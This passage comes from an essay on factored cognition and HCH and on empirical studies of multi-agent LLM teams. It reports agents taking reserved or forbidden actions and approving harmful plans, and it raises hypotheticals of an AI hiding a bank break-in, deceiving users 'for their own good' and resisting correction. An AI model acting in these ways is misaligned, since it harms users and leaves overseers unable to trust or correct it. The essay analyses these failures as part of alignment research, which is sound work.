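One of Wang's examples shows how a worker can lose the context of a question. The question asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, where someone had hidden an arbitrary number. At depth 2, DeepSeek v3.2 answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Nuclear physicists call these magic numbers because nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable, so the answer is a good one for somebody who has the question but not the text.

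In theory, deep trees should eventually have a large advantage over a single model. But Yang and colleagues also proved that one model that repeatedly condenses its own notes can solve anything that recursion to a fixed depth can. Recursion can solve more only if the number of levels grows with the problem, so experiments with three levels can't test whether deep trees have this advantage. They can show that splitting work makes models more reliable in practice, but one model with good notes could in principle do the same tasks.

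### Who finds the split

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much hints about dividing the problems matter. They ran the system at depth 1 with and without hints, using GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems built out of smaller ones that depend on each other.

| Problems solved (%) | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided model | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
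| Recursive model | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 50.6 |
| Recursive model with hints | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 did far worse when it had to organise the splitting itself than when it worked on each problem whole. With hints, it did better by splitting the work than by working on the whole problem. The workers could evidently handle the pieces, so the failure was mostly in how the system divided the problems. Wentworth's argument about scarce interfaces would predict this pattern.

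The results for chess and logic are less informative, because a program can solve many such puzzles without consulting another model. LongCoT-mini also consists of problems assembled from smaller ones, so every problem can be divided cleanly, which may not be true of real research problems.

Sandlund's experiment limits the workers more strictly. They have no programming environment and can only read a passage of the document or send a written task to a fresh copy of themselves. Each worker's instructions, everything it reads and everything it writes must fit within 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words.

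Models without special training used these tools badly. GPT-5.4 and others sometimes sent a copy of themselves the exact question they had received, a useless step that H must also avoid in HCH. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly, but it built such large trees that a test of 100 questions cost $300, and it counted too many items.

Sandlund therefore trained a smaller open Qwen model on examples of good splitting. One training question is how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper name than without. If each worker answers this for its own stretch of text, the top worker cannot combine the answers, because a section may begin in one stretch and end in another. It must instead have the workers return both counts for each section, then add up each count across workers before comparing the totals.

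After training, the tree scored 47.0% on OOLONG questions about documents of 320,000 tokens, nearly the same as the 47.9% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that read each document whole. At 10,000 tokens GPT-5.4 led by 72% to 61%. Both lost accuracy as the documents grew, but the tree lost less. There were only 30 questions for each length, and the tree was nine points behind at 160,000 tokens, so the figures show at most that it was roughly as good on long documents. Sandlund didn't match the two systems' computation, but the tree probably used less.

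The tree's score at finding the most common words in a text fell from 100% for documents of 10,000 tokens to 18% for documents of 320,000. Sandlund attributes the drop to workers passing on too little of what they had counted. A word can be common in a whole book without standing out in any one chapter, so a worker that reports only a chapter's most common words may leave it out. Reporting every word would solve this but make the messages much longer, and bandwidth limits trees of people for the same reason.

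The trained model chooses how to split each document, but it learned three general patterns for this from examples that Sandlund designed. One repeatedly halves the document, another passes running notes from each worker to the next, and the last handles items that cross a boundary. Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, but the model settled on simpler strategies that worked less well. A model can therefore learn to split a document from good examples, but it is less clear that it would discover how to split an unfamiliar kind of problem.

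### One model with the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many teams of models look good only because they use more computation. They begin with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything one model has in its context, and $M$ a message that somebody writes on the basis of $C$. Then

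$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from. So an ideal reader with the whole context will do at least as well as any reader who gets only messages.

The theorem is correct, but real workers don't make ideal use of what they read. The question "What is 47 × 36?" determines its answer, yet the partial products greatly help someone who can't multiply two-digit numbers in one step. Tran and Kiela recognise the related limit that models use long or messy contexts badly, so it still takes experiments to find out whether splitting helps.

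In their experiment, a single model and five kinds of team had the same allowance of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The questions required several facts in a row, such as the birthplace of a film's director and then the year that town was founded. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single model scored 42% on average, a team that took the steps in order 38%, and a team that worked on separate sub-questions in parallel 37%. The single model also tended to use less of its allowance.

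With 10,000 tokens for thinking, the single model reached 43%. Teams whose members each worked on the whole question, for example by debating it or by proposing answers for a judge to choose from, caught up at about 42%. The two teams that split the question were still behind, at 39% and 40%.

Tran and Kiela examined individual mistakes and found that the step-by-step team explored more possibilities but tended to drift from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, the team running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote down the correct answer at some point but then reported a different one.

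That team outperformed the single model only when Tran and Kiela damaged the text badly, for instance by replacing 70% of it with random words. This fits the results on long documents. One model can easily handle a short question, so splitting it only adds chances to lose information. But one model reading a list of thousands of entries makes many mistakes that a worker with a short list would avoid.

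Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a broader comparison using agents, which are models that can take actions such as searching the web or running programs. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and allowed each team no more total rounds of work than a single agent got.

Teams did best at financial analysis. A single agent scored 35%, and a team with a coordinator scored 63%, because its members could look into different sources at the same time. Teams did worst at planning in Minecraft, where a single agent scored 57%, a team with a coordinator 28%, and a team whose members never communicated 17%.

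Kim and colleagues give the example of making a wall out of a stone called diorite. A single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on the crafting grid and makes the wall. In the coordinated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked which materials were available and a third did the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes no time and everyone could see the materials, so two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up much of the budget. Crafting steps also have to happen in order, so agents can do little of the work in parallel.

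Teams had no advantage in software engineering either. They scored 2% to 15% below the single agent on real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, though Kim and colleagues used only 20 reports per combination. The review of earlier research in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists repeated work, too little variety and rising coordination overhead as explanations for why adding agents stops helping.

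Kim and colleagues found that, as a rule of thumb, adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, but it picks the best team structure in 87% of the cases they set aside for testing.

The study's agents could use the same tools as the single agent and gather whatever information they needed, so they were more like employees of a company than workers in HCH. The study therefore shows when dividing labour helps, but not how little a worker can see and still be useful.

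### Ten thousand agents on one equation

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a team of models had solved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time in three dimensions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found the result under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. They took less than 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars and reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model, which the company called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

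Two levels of assistants in Ought's thought experiment would make a team about as large as OpenAI's, but each assistant would have only 15 minutes. If all of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a century, and each had more than three days to follow one line of thought. An agent with three days could work out a new concept and then use it, while an assistant in Ought's tree would have to get the concept from someone else's notes.

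The proof shows that many strong workers in parallel can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Whether it also supports factored cognition depends on how the agents shared the work. We can't tell that from the number of agents and the hours they spent. They might have worked on small fragments of the problem. But 10,000 agents who each studied the whole problem and tried a different idea could also have succeeded, because only one had to find the right approach.

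Nobody could run the equal-computation comparison here, because a single agent working at the same speed would need a century to do as much work. So parallel work is clearly useful in practice, even if one agent could do the same things given enough time.

Mathematics also suits large teams because the final result can be checked without trusting any of the workers. OpenAI published its 166-page proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. If 9,999 agents had produced nonsense and one had produced a correct proof, the computer would have rejected the nonsense and accepted the proof. A team designing a transit system would have to rely on judgement to find the one good plan among 10,000.

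## Whether the workers' values pass to the whole

A city that takes a tree's advice on its transit system has to trust the tree's aims as well as its ability. Christiano intended those aims to come from H. Yudkowsky argued in March 2018 that H's aims might have no effect on what the tree does.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what a large tree would look like before anyone trained a fast model to imitate it. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass each other the phone numbers of further people, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's man who answers in Chinese without understanding it. His argument runs:

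1. An agent's values shape only what the agent understands.
2. In a large tree, no worker understands what the whole tree is doing.
3. So the workers' goodness need not shape what the whole tree does.

Yudkowsky thinks that Searle's Chinese room might well understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't, and that this is a problem for the man. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, his taste in food doesn't affect the order, because he doesn't know he is ordering. Similarly, a Turing machine's program doesn't become kind because kind people carry out its steps. Letting them write a different symbol when their conscience objects wouldn't help, since they can't tell which symbols do harm.

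The first premise is too strong. A clerk who never falsifies a figure makes a company's accounts more accurate without understanding the business, though accurate accounts are as useful to a swindler as to a charity. Concern for an outcome, such as a grandmother's happiness, can guide a worker only when the worker can tell which answer would help. The premise therefore holds for concern about outcomes, which is a large part of what H was supposed to contribute.

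The second premise depends on how much the H at the top can learn. To judge a plan that thousands of workers produced, this H can read an honest summary and needs to understand only the consequences H would care about, not how the plan works. A minister who can't build a dam can still reject one that would flood a village, as long as the summary mentions the village.

But someone has to know which consequences to mention. The copy of H who looked up the train might truthfully report "four hours, one change" and leave out that the lift is broken at the station where passengers change. A family with a pushchair might decide to drive if they knew about the lift, but a copy who saw only the question "How long does the train take?" had no reason to mention it. So a summary can mislead H without anyone lying. One critic of amplification went further and argued that there may be no neutral summary,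 because people's preferences are partly unformed and each way of presenting the options pushes them in some direction.

Sometimes no summary is enough for H to judge a plan, because the plan's consequences depend on a concept that H can't learn in the time available. H can ask other workers whether the plan is safe, but they may not be able to learn the concept in time either.

Yudkowsky argues only that the workers' goodness *need not* shape the whole. That is enough to refute the slogan that a group of aligned agents is itself aligned. Yudkowsky called this slogan a straw version of Christiano's view and asked what narrower assumption Christiano would put in its place.

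### Harmful searches that nobody intended

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the slogan. He said that misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures" and doesn't happen by magic. Optimising means searching through many possibilities for the one that scores best on some measure, and it causes trouble when the measure differs from what people want. Christiano's plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimising, combine them in ways that make the group more capable without introducing harmful optimising, and repeat.

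If this works, the tree will be good as long as nothing in it pushes towards harm, even if the workers don't understand the whole tree. It could still give bad advice by mistake, but not in pursuit of a wrong goal. Christiano still had to show that a group can become much more capable without any harmful search. He agreed with Yudkowsky that aligned workers can carry out unaligned optimisation, and thought their real disagreement was about how far people can split up thinking.

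*Universality and security amplification* gives an example of how workers might begin a harmful search by accident. They first ask, "What does the user want?", and receive a description of the user's values. Then they ask, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question sounds sensible, but together they can produce a harmful plan. Suppose the first answer is that the family wants to spend as little time and money on the trip as possible. The best plan by that description is to stay at home and telephone the grandmother. If the family would object, an even better plan might be to cancel the tickets before they notice. The worker who wrote the description forgot to say why the family was travelling, and the worker who read it had no reason to suspect an omission.

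In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a 2018 essay by Wei Dai, Christiano recommended that the second question instead be what to do given that the description is the workers' best guess about the user's values. That guess could be wrong, so a good answer might be to check with the family before cancelling anything. Christiano also warned against asking only for the fastest way to make the user some toast. The worker who looks for a method should consider its drawbacks at the same time, because a later worker may never see them.

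Under this advice, H passes on the doubt along with the question. But Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what H should do, and that common sense would not be enough. H would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble and avoid them at every node.

Harmful optimisation can also come from selection, when some answers spread through the group because people keep choosing them. Suppose that 1% of the plans a model proposes are misleading, and that H is ten times as likely to accept a misleading plan as an honest one. About 9% of the accepted plans are then misleading. If developers train the next model to imitate the accepted plans, and H keeps choosing the same way, the share rises to about 50% in the second round and 91% in the third. This happens because the misleading plans are more convincing, even though H never wanted them. Christiano thought that methods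 for making groups more reliable and harder to manipulate would probably solve this problem, though he said the tools for analysing it were missing.

Yudkowsky also worried about distillation. He granted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person, and considered this the most interesting idea in the scheme, but he thought an inexact imitation would be more dangerous. It is easy to test whether a program solves Rubik's cubes, but much harder to show that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. Similarly, a model that people can't distinguish from H in conversation may still differ from H in every way they can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped to have a more capable overseer inspect each new model, but amplification has to supply that overseer, so this safeguard depends on amplification working.

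### A hundred steps that people endorse

Ought hoped that a bad outcome would require a chain of steps, each of which a person had endorsed. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* relies on factored cognition to produce tasks short enough for people to demonstrate and judge. Ought also wanted to avoid training all the parts together on whether people liked the final result. A system trained that way may learn to look good during training, whatever it does later.

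Endorsement at each step makes it easier to find and repair a step that went wrong, but it gives less protection than it seems to against something going wrong in the first place. Suppose a plan depends on a hundred independent steps, each 99% likely to be sound. The chance that all are sound is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To raise this to 99%, each step would have to be 99.99% likely to be sound.

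The plan may still have a better than 37% chance of being good, because many unsound steps do no harm and checkers may catch others. If checkers repair nine out of ten unsound steps, the chance that none remains rises to about 90%. But a hundred steps that each seem reasonable can lead to a result nobody would endorse. If a hundred workers approve successive 1% increases in a budget, the final budget is 2.7 times the original.

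The calculation also assumes that the steps fail independently. Christiano distinguished two ways in which a copy of H might stop cooperating, one of which is pure chance. He imagined having an urge "to watch the world burn" on one day in a million. In the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion workers, about 1,100 would be having such a day. But if three copies answered each question and the majority decided, the urge could determine an answer only if at least two of the three had it. The chance of that is about three in a trillion for each question, or one in 300 that it happens anywhere in the tree.

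The other is an attack, such as a clever argument for sabotage, that would persuade all three copies. In the extreme case, one shared weakness corrupts either all hundred steps or none. The chance that all are sound is then 99% instead of 37%, but in the remaining 1% of cases no worker would notice the problem.

### Properties that survive being put together

In 2022 Wentworth made a more general version of Yudkowsky's point. He understands transistors, and he knows how to wire them into a processor, write a programming language for it and train a neural network in that language. But he doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network. People can therefore understand a system's parts and how they are connected without anyone understanding the whole. Similarly, harmless parts can form a harmful system. A transistor has no goals, but if AI systems can pursue goals at all, somebody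 can build such a system from transistors. An overseer who inspected every logic gate while a malicious program ran would find nothing suspicious.

Wentworth thought the same was true of corrigibility. Corrigible agents, in Christiano's sense, try to help the user and keep the user in control. Wentworth made an exception for very capable agents. If they could coordinate, and each could predict how its actions would affect the whole group, they would keep the group corrigible too. People in large organisations can't do this, and workers who each see only one page are even less able to.

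One reader replied that supporters of factored cognition don't expect good properties to carry over automatically. They think engineers can choose ways of combining parts that preserve those properties, as they already do in enormously complicated systems. This reader was more worried that equally powerful systems nobody understands might be much easier to build. Another reader doubted that people understand their existing systems well enough to find them reassuring.

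Bookkeeping provides examples for both sides. If every clerk records each payment as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, the company's books will balance, even though no clerk sees all of them. The inventors of double-entry bookkeeping designed it to have this property. But no rule about single entries can keep the company solvent, because solvency depends on what the company buys and sells.

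A tree can have some properties of the first kind. If workers can only return text to whoever asked them, the tree can affect the world only through the person who reads its final answer. Giving good advice is more like staying solvent. Christiano's suggestion that workers treat every description of the user's values as a guess falls in between. A worker can follow this rule on a single page, but nobody has proved what it guarantees about the whole tree.

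Whether values pass to the whole also depends heavily on how well the workers communicate. Optimists about HCH tend to assume that ordinary language is good enough, but Wentworth thinks some meaning gets lost. He observed that two people seldom disagree about what the word "tree" means, but clients often fail to explain to a seller what they want. If he is right, values are among the hardest things for one worker to pass to another.

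Splitting a question can reverse the advice even when the workers share the same values and answer clearly and honestly. Suppose three workers agree that the family should take the train only if it is both affordable and quick enough, but each has found different prices and timetables. The first thinks the train is both, the second thinks it is affordable but too slow, and the third thinks it is quick enough but too expensive. If the workers vote on each sub-question separately, "affordable" and "quick enough" each win by two to one, so the tree recommends the train. If they had voted on the whole question, two of the three would have said to drive. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

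### Short messages and missing context

Workers need to be hard to manipulate, but they also need to know enough to judge what a request is for. To guard against manipulation, Christiano proposed keeping messages short and splitting up long ones. For example, if reading a certain phrase made H break down, each worker could see only one word of the sentence and use pointers for the rest, so nobody would have to read the phrase.

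A seductive argument is a harder case, because someone has to decide whether it is right. Christiano suggested that workers could judge its structure without reading the parts that might sway them. A worker might ask, for example, how to find out whether the claim behind one pointer follows from the claims behind two others. He saw a risk that people can't evaluate arguments this way.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argued that splitting a task may also destroy the knowledge that makes workers corrigible. Christiano had accepted that a tree translates less well when no worker may read a whole sentence, and Wei Dai thought it could lose skill at being helpful in the same way. To be corrigible, Wei Dai tries to form a picture of the user from all the available information, uses it to work out what a request means, and balances the request against the user's morals and the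 need to keep the user in control. People can do this without being able to explain how. Workers who see only small pieces would take requests too literally, often without noticing that the words were ambiguous.

Larger pieces would let workers use their full judgement but would again expose them to manipulation. The tree could try to learn about helpfulness from people outside it, but Wei Dai pointed out that this involves the same trade-off. A long exchange might corrupt those people, while a short one would leave out much of what they know. The essay concludes that there is no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

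Christiano responded by asking less of the workers. Wei Dai had imagined a user telling an AI system to make some money, and the system secretly hacking into a bank because it doesn't know the user would consider this wrong. Christiano called this incompetence, and said the system would be incorrigible only if it hid the break-in because it expected the user to object, or if it weakened the user's usual means of correcting it. He thought developers had a better chance of preventing these behaviors than of preventing every misunderstanding, because a system has to do them actively. If he is right, workers can get some of the user's morals wrong as long as they leave the user able to correct the result.

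This makes the problem smaller, but a worker may also need context to recognise a threat to the user's control. A worker who sees only the question "Which booking site sends no confirmation email?" can't tell whether someone wants to keep the family's inbox tidy or to book the tickets before the family can object.

The whole tree may also be open to manipulation even when no single worker is. Trees with pointers can run any program, so a document could contain a program that the workers carry out one harmless step at a time. One reader pointed out that limiting what each worker sees protects that worker but makes such a program harder to notice, which leaves the whole tree less secure. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that splitting messages in this way could not secure the tree on its own.

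A compromise would be to have a second set of workers read the records of the first and look for signs of manipulation. This would roughly double the work, and the inspectors would need enough context to recognise a threat, which could expose them to it too. Nobody has found a message length that tells workers enough and still keeps them safe, though one may exist.

### Where H would deceive

If none of this goes wrong and the tree judges exactly as H would, one critic pointed out, HCH is an agent rather than a tool and will deceive people whenever H would think it right. In the critic's example, someone asks H for the capital of France, and H knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. H answers "42", and a tree that shares H's values will do the same rather than answer "Paris".

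Such cases may be more common in a tree than in H's own life. Few people ever have to choose between telling a lie and letting a disaster happen, but a tree that understands far more than anyone else could face such choices regularly. As the critic put it, a person who would not do something today might do it with a trillion dollars. So H's honesty at work and at home doesn't show that HCH would be honest too.

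A defender of the scheme replied that developers need only a meek research assistant that works on whatever they ask and helps them design something better. The critic answered that the reason to trust HCH is that it imitates H, and a meek assistant would have to stop imitating H in exactly these cases. Blocking off-topic answers would not be enough, because an H who believed the world depended on "42" would try to work the number into a sentence about Paris.

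It seems more promising to choose an H who thinks it is wrong to deceive the tree's users even for their own good. This would change what H wants to say, not just what H can get past a filter. But nobody can observe beforehand how a person would behave with the knowledge and power of a whole tree.

Copies of H might also deceive each other. Suppose a copy near the bottom has just read a harrowing report on motorway accidents and can send only one line upwards. This copy may fear that the H at the top, who hasn't read the report, will underestimate the danger, and so may write "driving is very dangerous" instead of giving the accident rate. The two copies have the same values, but they have different aims for the message because they have different information. If many copies exaggerate like this, the H at the top may learn to discount true warnings as well.

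### Parts with agendas of their own

Dennett came to see neurons as competitors rather than obedient clerks, and concluded that he had stopped taking the mind apart "at least one step too early". A computer's parts have nothing to gain or lose, which he thought was why people sense that a computer could never care about anything. He still thought neurons cooperate well, unlike cancer cells, which multiply at the body's expense.

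Dennett also speculated that some neurons might have recovered the selfish habits of their free-living ancestors. The blog Conscious Entities rejects this idea, partly because neurons depend too heavily on the cells that support them to act independently. That is a fair objection to the idea of neurons rebelling, but a part can have its own agenda without rebelling. An employee who works hard for a bonus may follow every instruction and still neglect whatever the bonus doesn't cover.

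Dennett repeated his change of mind in a 2017 book. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, argue that this change causes more trouble than he realised. A psychologist who starts from the whole person might divide memory into storing and retrieving, and then look for the neurons that do each job. A scientist who starts from the neurons might find a network that predicts whether some property P is present, where P plays no role in any account of remembering. The two descriptions might never correspond, because what is relevant to the network's task may not be relevant to the person.

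Gessell and De Brigard worried about the future of neuroscience and did not discuss HCH, but their point applies to any whole made of parts with aims. A person can want to visit her grandmother even though none of her neurons does, so if neurons have aims at all, a whole can have aims that none of its parts share. Good parts are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good whole. How the parts affect each other matters more than whether they resemble the whole, as Block also concluded about minds within minds.

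*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that builds on Dennett's later view, holds that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler desires, much as homuncular functionalists build intelligence out of simpler abilities. The talk contrasts a stereotypical corporation, which keeps pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, with a volunteer club, whose goals shift as members join or leave because they are a compromise among what the members want. On this view, a real mind is like the club because its goals are made up of its parts' goals, not just served by the parts. Systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, don't seem to have goals built this way, which may explain why people doubt that AlphaGo really cares about winning.

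The contrast is too simple, since real companies also change with their staff. It also doesn't prove that caring always requires parts that care, but it is a useful way to describe the trees. A tree whose workers only apply rules resembles the corporation, because replacing the workers wouldn't change its aims, which come from whoever wrote the rules. If the workers use their own judgement, the tree is more like a club in which every member is the same person.

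According to *Desire homuncularism*, it is also harder to fake the achievement of a club's goals. False numbers in a spreadsheet could satisfy a company that cares only about profit, but convincing a club that it had succeeded would mean fooling members who care about different things. HCH loses most of this protection, because a trick that fools one copy of H will probably fool the rest. A varied team in the role of H would keep more of it, though its members would have to settle whose values count.

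The talk adds that a system that really cares about its goals is more likely to fight for them, while an indifferent one is easier to shut down. If so, the arrangement that best preserves H's values in the whole tree would also make the tree more likely to resist correction, unless H cares about staying correctable as much as about anything else.

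## How teams of AI agents keep or lose their goals

Yudkowsky worried that good workers might not make a good whole, but he was discussing hypothetical trees of workers. Researchers have since given the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, and compared how well each kept to what the user wanted. The teams often did worse, for at least three reasons: the agent that acted didn't know the goal, it knew the goal but left it to others, or the agents were working for different people. The argument about limited context predicts only the first of these, so a team's poor score doesn't by itself support that argument.

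### A problem that belongs to nobody

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between catching cases and saving money. The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught.

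In the plain team, a project manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The coders couldn't message each other, but they shared a folder and could run the whole program. The table shows how many points each alternative scored above the plain team, based on roughly 30 runs per arrangement.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
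|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, lost the most by working in a team. But on a second task, recommending 50 news articles without spreading misinformation, its team was only 3 points behind a single agent, while the other models' teams were 12 to 17 points behind. So a good result on one task is weak evidence of how the same model's team will behave on another.

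Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. It can occur before or after anyone discovers the problem. A coder who has finished one module may never run the whole program on patient data, so nobody discovers that it sends sick people home. A coder who does discover this may say somebody else should fix it, argue that it doesn't need fixing, or say nothing.

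Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in each run had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in team runs than in single-agent runs, although a team had nine agents who could have done them.

Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points above the plain team. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the program reduced the gap to 18 points. Adjusting for whether anyone noticed harm reduced it to 17, and adjusting for whether anyone tried to fix the harm reduced it to 4. This suggests that failing to act on harm mattered more than failing to notice it, but the agents chose these behaviours themselves, so the figures can't prove what caused the gap. On the news task, the same adjustments explained only 16% of the gap.

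The group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview, less than half of it for Opus 4.7 and none for Opus 4.6. Agents can mention a problem in a chat without settling who has to solve it. Having agents review each other's modules didn't reliably help either, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Review may even make other agents less careful, since each can assume that somebody else is checking.

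Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety also failed to close the sepsis gap. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. It raised the average score by 26 points, mostly because somebody now tested the program and fixed what was wrong. The contrast is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, because the eight coders had also been told to fix any problem they saw, wherever it came from.

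The safety document, a list of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing the work and gave to every coder, worked differently. It raised scores by 15 points on average without making agents more likely to test the program or notice harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, though Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent on the news task.

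With both remedies, the Mythos Preview team caught far more sepsis cases than the single agent in the table, which had no special safety instructions. The improved teams did about as well as single agents whose instructions stressed safety, so the wording of the instructions may account for much of the teams' lead.

Shen and colleagues also had teams write business proposals based on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies, such as a bank that wanted to earn more from its loans. A model graded the proposals against Claude's published principles on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus 4.1 teams scored 0.48 lower than single agents, but the difference was only 0.05 with Opus 4.5. The sepsis gap also nearly vanished with Opus 4.5. However, Srinivasan and colleagues found a large gap in the later Opus 4.6, so the problem doesn't steadily shrink with newer models. GPT-4.1 teams and single agents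 both scored low, so there was no comparable gap between them.

The transcripts of the business teams show two ways of losing a goal. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethical concerns, while agents with broad roles raised them, as the argument about limited context predicts. Second, when an agent did object, its colleagues sometimes ignored the message and stopped emailing that agent. More context would not have helped them, because they had already received the warning.

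### Requirements that never arrive

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, isolated the loss of information more cleanly. They gave agents 100 versions of a bank's checks on new customers and counted how often a fact one agent found was missing from the reports passed to whoever had to act on it. A single agent can't lose facts this way because it makes no reports. With Qwen2.5-32B, a three-stage pipeline lost 9 of 16 facts, and a coordinator with specialised helpers lost 22 of 26. With the stronger GPT-4.1 mini, the pipeline lost 1 of 30 and the coordinator setup lost 1 of 18.

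In some cases, the missing fact was that a company had a hidden owner whom the bank should have investigated. In others, a customer shared a politician's name, and the missing fact was that the customer had a different birthday and nationality, so the bank treated an innocent person as suspicious. Agents handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish, so the experiment is better evidence of how facts get lost than of how often a good team would fail.

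Some facts may survive better than the limits on using them. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports that summaries tend to keep a fact but drop a limit such as "for the scheduler only". Stronger models can also leave out essential information. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had a helper build a program for reviewing contracts but didn't pass on the name of the field that held the attached file, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

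A requirement can also lose its force even though it stays in the message. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used cases in which a reviewer had correctly noticed an obstacle, such as a missing security approval. Another agent saw only a handoff note and chose what to do. When the note stated the requirement plainly, the agent never took a forbidden action. When the note left the matter to somebody else, the requirement lost its force in 77% of cases, and the agent took a forbidden action in 61%. One agent's habit of leaving things to others can therefore keep the next agent from learning what is required.

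Sun and colleagues then restored the full requirement to 64 damaged notes, which cut forbidden actions from 85% to zero. This shows that the wording of the notes caused the failures. Failure rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately produced bad notes and told the acting agent not to treat mere caveats as obstacles.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents on 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions. For example, an agent could prepare supplier payments but not send them without approval. Across six model configurations, single agents took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. In trees of supervisors and workers, the rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The deeper trees also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause.

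Checking each action against the user's original request reduced violations for every model and lowered task completion by only 1.6 points. This suggests that the limit was lost as agents passed the task down, although the check would also stop an agent that knew the limit and ignored it. Vaniver's idea of sending HCH's workers the whole chain of questions above theirs would also show them the original request, but it would make messages longer.

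Teams whose members handed work to each other as equals, without supervisors, took reserved actions in 0.6% to 0.8% of tasks. They were about as safe as single agents, but they completed 86% of the tasks, compared with 97% for the trees. A team can also look safer because one member refuses to do the work. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) reports that this is mostly how a planning agent protects a team from harmful requests.

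Agents that don't know a rule do not always break it. In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), violations were concentrated in cases where the acting agent didn't know another department's policy, but the violation rate ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini. A cautious agent can partly make up for missing context, though often by doing less.

### One agent for everyone or one for each

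Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied 77 scenarios in which users had to share a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Either one coordinator served everyone or each user had their own agent, which could usually message the others.

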